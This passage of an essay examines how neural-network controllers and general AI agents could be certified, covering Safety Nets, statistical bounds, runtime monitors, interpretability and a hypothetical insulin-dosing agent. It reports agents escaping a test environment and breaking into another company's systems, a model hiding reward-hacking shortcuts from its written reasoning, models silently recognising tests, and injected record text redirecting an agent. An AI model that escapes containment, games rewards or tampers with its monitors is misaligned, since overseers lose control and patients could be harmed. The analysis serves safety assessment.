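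However, the premise fits the initial approval better than what follows. When a system goes outside its bounds, an investigator has to find out why. A pilot who can override the system also needs a way to judge when to do so, and a low failure rate doesn't help with that.

The second premise depends on the substitutes that applicants can offer. Safety Nets, statistical certification and runtime monitors are the main candidates.

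### Safety Nets

The Safety Net method, which Christensen and colleagues analysed in August 2026, gives the strongest guarantee. It pairs the network with a small lookup table that holds the right advisory for every grid point where the network disagrees with the reference. In flight, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

The horizontal version has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to closest approach, and each network covers 53,792 grid points. On average the networks match the reference at 99.65% of the points, and the lookup table handles the remaining points, roughly 7,500 out of 2.15 million. The vertical version has nine networks, which match at 97.77% of 36.5 million points. The complete horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 222.83 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for an implementation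 that uses only tables.

An explanation of the weights would add nothing to this guarantee. Even a badly trained network would pass; it would just need a larger lookup table. This is the best evidence for the sceptic's second premise. But the 11 EASA objectives that Christensen and colleagues match to their method include none of the explainability objectives, so an applicant following EASA's guidance would still have to address those.

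The guarantee applies only to the grid points. The system rounds each encounter to the nearest one, so the network receives only inputs that have been checked. But the advisory is then correct for the rounded encounter, which differs slightly from the real one. Neighbouring grid points are nine degrees apart in bearing and, at the longest distances, 8,000 feet apart in distance. The original tables interpolate between points instead of rounding.

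A version from 2021 used verifiers to check whole regions, but only for one pair of speeds and a time to closest approach of zero. In a talk on MathWorks's website, Collins Aerospace presents a related method for networks with a few bounded inputs. Engineers divide the input space into regions and prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one.

Size may be a harder problem. The horizontal version assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points per network. At the same error rate and in the same storage format, one network's lookup table would take up over 800 MiB, more than the entire memory of a current flight management computer. A more compact format could shrink the tables more than tenfold, but the system would still need one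 for each network.

Safety Nets could also make formal explanations much easier to compute. Because the system uses only grid points, a program can find every abductive explanation of an advisory by searching the grid, without a verifier. The horizontal version has five varying inputs, so the program would check all 32 subsets of them against 2.15 million points, which should take a few seconds at most. Unlike explanations of a single network, these explanations could include the previous advisory.

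### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a method that needs neither a reference table nor access to the weights. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. A program called RoMA then takes an input that the network classifies correctly and disturbs it at random many times. Each time, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error. A second program, gRoMA, averages the estimates over many inputs and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate.

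In an earlier test that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of the exact failure probabilities. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

This is fast, but the method's main example requires far greater precision. In that example, an automatic emergency braking system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl describe it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. Their bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. With n inputs, the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

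√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − α. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. To bring this margin down to one in a billion, n would have to be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, that would take some 73,000 years, even if the network never made a mistake. A car also processes many images an hour, so the permitted failure rate per image would be lower still. With a margin of one in a thousand, 2.3 million images would be enough, so the method is more realistic for functions whose failure does little harm.

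Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. The confidence values may not follow a bell curve, and the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed disturbances. Random samples can miss a narrow region where the network fails. For the braking controller, if RoMA moved each input by up to 0.2 from its actual value, the car would brake in every sample, so the test would not reveal the temperature fault. Levy and Perl also state that their framework does not address explainability.

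### Runtime monitors with a simple fallback

With a runtime monitor, the applicant may not have to prove anything about the network. The monitor is a separate component, written in ordinary code with ordinary trace links, that checks the network's inputs or outputs and switches to a simple fallback if they cross a limit. As long as the monitor and the fallback work, the whole system stays within the limit, whatever the network does. Levy and Perl suggest adding a monitor to their own method, so that a car outside its certified conditions would carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

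A monitor's benefit depends on what share of failures it catches. If a network fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a monitor that catches 99% of these failures reduces the rate to once in 10 million hours. To reach once in a billion hours, it would have to catch 99.99%. False alarms also reduce the benefit. ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so a monitor that gave a false alarm on one update in 10,000 would interrupt the system about every three hours.

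Engineers have to be able to write the limit down, and the fallback has to be safe. An insulin pump can return to a steady background dose, and a car can often slow down and stop. A collision avoidance system has no such neutral option, because displaying "clear of conflict" at the wrong moment is dangerous. It would need a second system, such as TCAS, to take over. Checking that each input is within its normal range wouldn't catch the temperature fault, which occurs at ordinary values.

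### What explanations can still add

All of these substitutes compare the network with a standard that people supplied in advance, whether a reference table, a set of correct answers or a limit. The sceptic's second premise holds when that standard covers everything that matters, as it nearly does for the collision network. It is weakest for a driving network, which has no such standard.

An explanation can reveal a property that nobody thought to state. Engineers are unlikely to write "the car must not brake for the shadow of a bridge" until they have seen a car do it. An explanation of one needless stop could reveal the problem, and they could then state the property and check it across the ODD. EASA similarly notes that explainability for developers strengthens the evidence that a network has no unintended function.

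A sceptic could fairly reply that an engineer with a three-input controller can go through the inputs one by one and ask whether each should affect the decision, without any explanation. Checking the rule "temperature alone never changes the decision" means comparing two runs of the network, so computer scientists call it a hypersafety property. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* presents methods for verifying such properties.

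Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, verified a related property, monotony, in a network that estimates braking distance. Monotony means the output never moves in the wrong direction as an input rises. For example, a heavier aircraft should never get a shorter estimate, all else equal. Engineers can state this rule from basic physics.

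For a controller with a few inputs, a thorough list of properties can therefore serve most of the purposes of explanations. As the number of inputs grows, the list becomes harder to complete and explanations become more valuable, but formal explanations become harder to compute. For a camera-based network, engineers will probably have to use heuristic explanations to look for suspicious dependences, then check each one with a verifier or with edited images.

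### What authorities have said about formal methods

Formal methods are already an accepted way to verify conventional software. Urban describes them as well established in the certification of critical applications. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that EASA and the FAA both recognise, sets out how applicants can use formal methods for aircraft software.

EASA has gone furthest towards accepting formal methods for neural networks, though only in guidance. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, it anticipates that these methods will be a "promising" means of showing that a network is robust in adverse conditions. For now, it considers them limited to local evaluations, which check the network around particular inputs. It also suggests using them to search for inputs that cause failures, which engineers can add to the training data. EASA is more definite about converting a trained network to run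 on an aircraft's hardware. It expects that applicants will need specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties.

Some of this thinking came from a joint project with Collins Aerospace, which reported in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. The team demonstrated them on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. EASA does not recommend a particular tool and wants the tools to scale better. In slides about the project, Cofer describes formal methods as a proposed "anticipated means of compliance" for objectives "validated by EASA". The word "anticipated" matters because EASA has not committed to accepting a formal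 proof in any particular project.

The results fed into MLEAP. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the project's aim as recommending methods and tools for meeting the requirements on machine learning components. An EASA project page describes formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives" and lists drone collision avoidance among the project's three test cases. EASA expects the final report to support its rulemaking on AI. But explainability was not one of the project's main technical themes, so its findings concern the use of formal methods to verify networks rather than explain them.

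No authority or standards body appears to have named formal explanations as acceptable evidence. One reason may be that the field treats explainability and verifiability as separate challenges, as Delseny and colleagues do, while a formal explanation falls under both. An applicant could still propose formal explanations as its method under EXP-03 and use the proofs as evidence of validity under EXP-17, without waiting for a new rule.

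## What follows for certifying more general AI agents?

A language model generates text word by word and can do many jobs, unlike a collision-avoidance network, a driving network or an insulin controller, which each do one. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it read files, call other programs and work over many steps. Such agents do not fit well into the rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices, which all assume a stated intended function, a bounded operating domain, a fixed version and a known user.

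Suppose a hospital wants an agent to adjust insulin infusions in intensive care. A manufacturer builds it on a general-purpose language model that it rents from another company. The agent reads each patient's record and glucose readings, takes typed requests from staff and sets the pump rate. A nurse might type "keep her below 180 tonight, but go easy, she isn't eating". The hospital wants an agent because a conventional controller can't use that instruction.

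### Four things the rules take for granted

| Presupposition | Where the rules rely on it | The infusion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated function | The "intended function" of aircraft systems, the intended use of devices, and the car maker's account of what its system does | Partly whatever staff type |
| Bounded domain | The ODD for aircraft and cars, and the intended patients for devices | Any text in the record may affect the dose |
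| Fixed version | The FAA's "learned" AI, the FDA's change control plans, and the software version in car logs | The model, its instructions and its tools can all change |
| Known user | Trained pilots, drivers with a manual, and trained wearers | Anyone who can write in the record |

The manufacturer could state the function narrowly, as keeping blood glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL. Engineers can test that statement, but it leaves out the nurse's instruction. A broader statement, such as "does what staff reasonably ask", includes the instruction, but nobody can derive a complete set of tests from it. The broader statement also undermines EASA's goal of showing that there are no unintended behaviours, because engineers can recognise an unintended behaviour only if someone has stated what the agent is for.

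The operating domain is easy to specify for glucose readings but not for text. A 50-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but no range check can separate the safe ones from the rest. Text, unlike a glucose reading, can also change the agent's task. If someone pastes an old letter containing the words "stop all insulin" into the record, the agent may follow them as an instruction.

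Small changes in wording matter too. Levy and Perl cite research in which rewording harmful requests, without changing their meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Those tests did not involve insulin, but the manufacturer would have to show that "go easy" and "be cautious" lead to similar doses.

A fixed version is easier to arrange. The manufacturer can run its own frozen copy of the model if the developer will license one. If the manufacturer only rents access, the developer decides when to replace the model. A certificate would have to cover more than the frozen weights, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the manufacturer's standing instructions, the programs it can call, anything it stores between sessions and the randomness in how it picks words.

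Accident investigators need the same frozen version. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at the AI company OpenAI got out of their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the event.

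The manufacturer can also restrict the agent's users to trained staff, but everyone who writes in the record influences the agent too. A trained nurse may also be a weak safeguard. If the agent changes the rate every hour, a nurse with several patients won't reread the record behind each change. EASA advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic, and writes that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

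Engineering and contracts can therefore largely solve the problems of version and users. Function and domain are harder, because narrowing them takes away the reason for using a general agent.

### What regulators have said about general models

EASA's draft concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, covers only systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any job, as "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Language models are in scope, though, and an applicant may use an off-the-shelf one under strict limits on criticality and after carefully evaluating its performance.

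EASA bases this distinction on how a model is used. An applicant could propose a language model that suggests maintenance checks, but not the same model as a crew member that does whatever the captain asks. The criticality limits probably reflect a gap in the evidence. Learning assurance requires an applicant to show how the training data was collected and how well it represents the ODD, and a company that buys a finished model can't show either.

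The FDA is at an earlier stage. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, which has even less standing than draft guidance. In it, the agency asks for views on how to assess the risk of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The FDA's paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The infusion agent would rank high on both counts, because it changes the dose itself and too much insulin can kill. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the scheme but wants the FDA to refine it. The scheme may well change, because patients, providers and manufacturers submitted hundreds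 of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The FDA is also considering whether to require some generative devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Such tests would suit an agent whose function nobody can fully state, because examiners can sample tasks without listing them all. Medical boards license doctors through exams and supervised practice, without requiring an explanation of how their brains work.

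The comparison with doctors has limits. If an agent passed 300 independent, representative tests without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). With hourly rate changes, a 1% error rate would mean about one dangerous error per patient every four days. A doctor's exam may be no longer, but examiners know from long experience how people who pass it behave afterwards, and they have no such experience with agents. If a hospital uses fifty copies of the same agent, all fifty may also make the same mistake.

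Some legal experts doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Some generative devices may also face weaker requirements. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal policy of letting medical AI reach patients first and requiring proof of its safety later.

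Car rules don't appear to have a category for general-purpose models. The UN and EU regulations define the systems they cover by what the car does, so a manufacturer that used a language model for driving would have to document it like any other system. If passengers could tell the car how to drive, their instructions would presumably count as an input, and the manufacturer would have to describe how they affect the car's behaviour.

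The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, partly by requiring their developers to give documentation to companies that build on them. Levy and Perl put the threshold for extra duties at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A company that turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on a provider's duties. The infusion agent's manufacturer would therefore bear most of the responsibility for it, while knowing less about the model's training than the developer does.

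### Proofs about language models

Formal explanations are far out of reach for general AI agents. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had about 70,000 parameters each, while the largest language models have a trillion or more, at least 14 million times as many.

Faster verifiers wouldn't be enough, because the definition of an abductive explanation works badly for text. Suppose an engineer wants to know which words in a 2,000-word record guarantee that the agent lowers the rate. An abductive explanation must guarantee that decision however the remaining, "free" words are changed. A dozen neighbouring free words could be changed into an order to raise the rate, so the explanation would have to include most of the record. The engineer could allow only synonyms as replacements. Even then, 300 free words with two synonyms each would give about 10¹⁴³ versions to verify, and the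 proof would cover only rewordings of the same record.

Researchers have turned an understanding of a network into a proof, but only for very small cases. The research programme MATS lists work by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues on networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 pairs to combine. A proof that used the researchers' account of the mechanism ran three times as fast as checking every case, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The method is encouraging, but these networks were small enough to check exhaustively, which is impossible for a language model.

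Statistical certification could in principle work on a rented model, because it doesn't need access to the weights. But Levy and Perl's method assumes that the data fit a bell curve. Their example of data that don't is text given to a language model with typing errors, which nurses in a hurry often make.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they act. The infusion agent might write that it will lower the rate from 3 to 2 units an hour because the patient isn't eating. This resembles the explanation EASA wants for pilots, and the nurse could check it against the record. But the agent may have lowered the rate for some other reason, just as the reasons a driving model states may not be the actual reasons for its actions.

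Training can easily make written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

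*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, shortcuts the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 per 100 initial shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

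If approval depends on sensible-looking reasoning, developers have a motive to train models to produce it, and that training makes the reasoning less informative. An authority that accepts written reasoning as evidence should ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised it. The manufacturer of the infusion agent may not know, because another company trained the model.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

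The July break-in shows both the value and the weakness of this evidence. According to Henry, the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They found small but successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out that they had missed better ones. Yet OpenAI concluded that if its monitoring of written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

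An agent's written reasoning is better suited to detecting problems than to supporting certification. Reasoning that reveals a forbidden plan is strong evidence of a problem, but innocent reasoning is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Engineers can still test a stated reason by removing the fact it cites. Suppose the agent lowers the rate in 90 of 100 runs on the same record, citing the fact that the patient isn't eating. The engineers delete every mention of this from the record and run the agent another 100 times. If it still lowers the rate in 88 runs, that fact hardly mattered. If it does so in only 15, the stated reason was probably a real one. A single rerun wouldn't be enough, because the agent's outputs vary from run to run.

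### Reading the model's internal activity

Many interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, hoped to divide it into components that people could understand and then describe how those components work together. That description would have given certifiers something close to the old trace links. Anthropic's team has shifted its focus away from this goal. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

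One obstacle is that many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In one early image model, for example, a neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that nobody can therefore interpret them without first training a second model to separate the concepts.

Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, disagrees in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for much of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in that early image model's last layer were easy to interpret, but with better designs, 99% to 100% of them are. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, a certifier who knew what every neuron responds to would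 still have to work out what the agent would do for a particular patient.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a less ambitious tool. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about the activity. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. This is relevant to the FDA's idea of competence tests, because an agent that can recognise a test might behave differently on the ward.

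These descriptions could still be wrong, because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, which provide the kind of evidence that EASA's validity objective lacks. Simpler detectors, called probes, have a related weakness in that they find correlations, not causes, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A probe might show that the infusion agent's activity represents the patient's age, but not that the dose depended on it.

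Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A certifier could count them as an additional safeguard but shouldn't base an agent's approval on them.

### Certifying only narrow uses

Authorities could approve a general model for one stated use at a time. This requires little new law, and EASA's draft already works this way. With a narrow use, the manufacturer can state the agent's function, write tests for it and tell nurses what the agent is for.

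Restricting a general model to one use leaves its other capabilities in place. DO-178C allows an aircraft to carry code that it doesn't use, but the applicant has to show that nothing can activate that code by accident. Most of a general language model's capabilities would be irrelevant to insulin dosing, and nobody can show that an odd note in the patient's record won't activate some of them.

A manufacturer could respond by using the general model only during development. It could train a small network on the large model's dosing decisions, much as AIDANET's developers trained theirs on a conventional algorithm, and submit only the small network for approval. The small network would lack most of the large model's unrelated abilities, and engineers could compare the two. But it would also copy the large model's mistakes, so trials would still have to show that the doses are good. If it took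 only numbers as input, it also couldn't follow the nurse's instruction.

### Certifying a verified shell

Another approach is to certify the ordinary software around the model and leave the model uncertified. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools used by approved organisations, writing that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". This works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If an agent plans a flight, a conventional program can check the fuel, runway lengths and closed airspace, so the certifier doesn't need to know how the agent chose the route.

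An insulin dose is harder to check because the right rate depends on the patient. Suppose the shell, a form of runtime monitor, caps the rate at 6 units an hour. If the agent confuses two patients and gives 5 units an hour to someone who needs 1, the cap has no effect. Limiting how fast the rate can change helps more. If each change can be at most 1 unit an hour, with a new glucose reading before each, the agent needs four changes to go from 1 to 5. The shell can stop the infusion as soon as glucose falls below a set level.

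A capable agent might also interfere with the shell. If the shell takes its glucose readings from a record that the agent can edit, the shell's guarantee no longer holds. This is plausible, because the agents in the July break-in escaped the environment meant to contain them.

Designers can reduce the risk by connecting the shell directly to the glucose meter and giving the agent only one command, a request for a new rate. This approach seems adequate for a single pump, but it becomes harder with each new permission, such as ordering tests or messaging the pharmacy, because each needs its own checks. A hospital that bought a general agent will probably want to add permissions.

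### Safety cases and continuing assessment

Authorities could also stop approving agents as fixed products. The developer would submit a safety case, and outside assessors would keep examining the agent and could withdraw its approval. The draft UN regulation on automated driving moves in this direction. This approach suits agents because their models change often and many of their failures will come from situations that nobody listed. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, use the year's incidents to argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

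Developers of the most advanced models already publish parts of such an argument. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control, sets out key assumptions and includes independent external testing.

But a safety case needs a stated use, and a general agent doesn't have one. Google instead organises its argument around severe harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model could do well in evaluations of all these harms and still give a patient too much insulin. The developer also chooses much of the evidence, and without a fixed threshold, assessors may find it hard to refuse certification.

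Supporters could reply that the model's developer and the device manufacturer should each make part of the case. The developer would cover severe harms that can arise in any use, and the manufacturer would cover harms specific to insulin delivery. Assessors would need access to the frozen model and its logs, and the right to run their own tests.

Approval could begin with what EASA's draft calls "shadow operations". Here, the agent would propose rates for real patients while staff set the actual ones. With 20 patients and hourly proposals, the hospital would collect 3,000 proposals in about a week. If none were dangerous, the hospital could be 95% confident that the agent makes dangerous proposals less than about once in a thousand. This calculation assumes independent cases, but hourly proposals for the same patient are not independent.

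A shell around one stated use is currently the most defensible choice for the infusion agent. A safety case could strengthen the shell, but without the shell, the safety case would have to rely on tests, written reasoning and internal monitors, none of which can yet rule out a rare overdose.

### What carries over from the three sectors

Authorities can still demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm. The FDA's two questions about generative devices are already close to EASA's combination of authority and criticality. Device makers trace each hazard to a control, and this also works for an agent as long as the control is outside the model.

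Recording requirements carry over to more general agents with some changes. The hospital would have to save all the text the agent read, the result of every program it called, and the exact version of the model, instructions and tools. The agent must not be able to edit the record. Investigators can establish that a collision happened from a car's log that leaves out the camera images, but they might not be able to tell what task an agent was carrying out if its log leaves out the text it read.

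Certification methods that start from a stated function don't transfer to more general agents. Engineers have no written requirements to trace, and they can't show that test data cover the domain because it has no defined boundaries. They also have no reference to check the agent against. The smaller controllers are easy to check because engineers can compare the collision network with its table and AIDANET with its original algorithm, but the hospital has no earlier system that follows typed requests.

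User training also becomes less effective. A pilot can learn how a network with only five possible advisories behaves, but a nurse can't practise every request to a general agent, and what the nurse learns may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. A change control plan could require each new version to pass the same tests on simulated patients, but those tests would cover glucose control, not the unforeseen requests the hospital bought the agent to handle.
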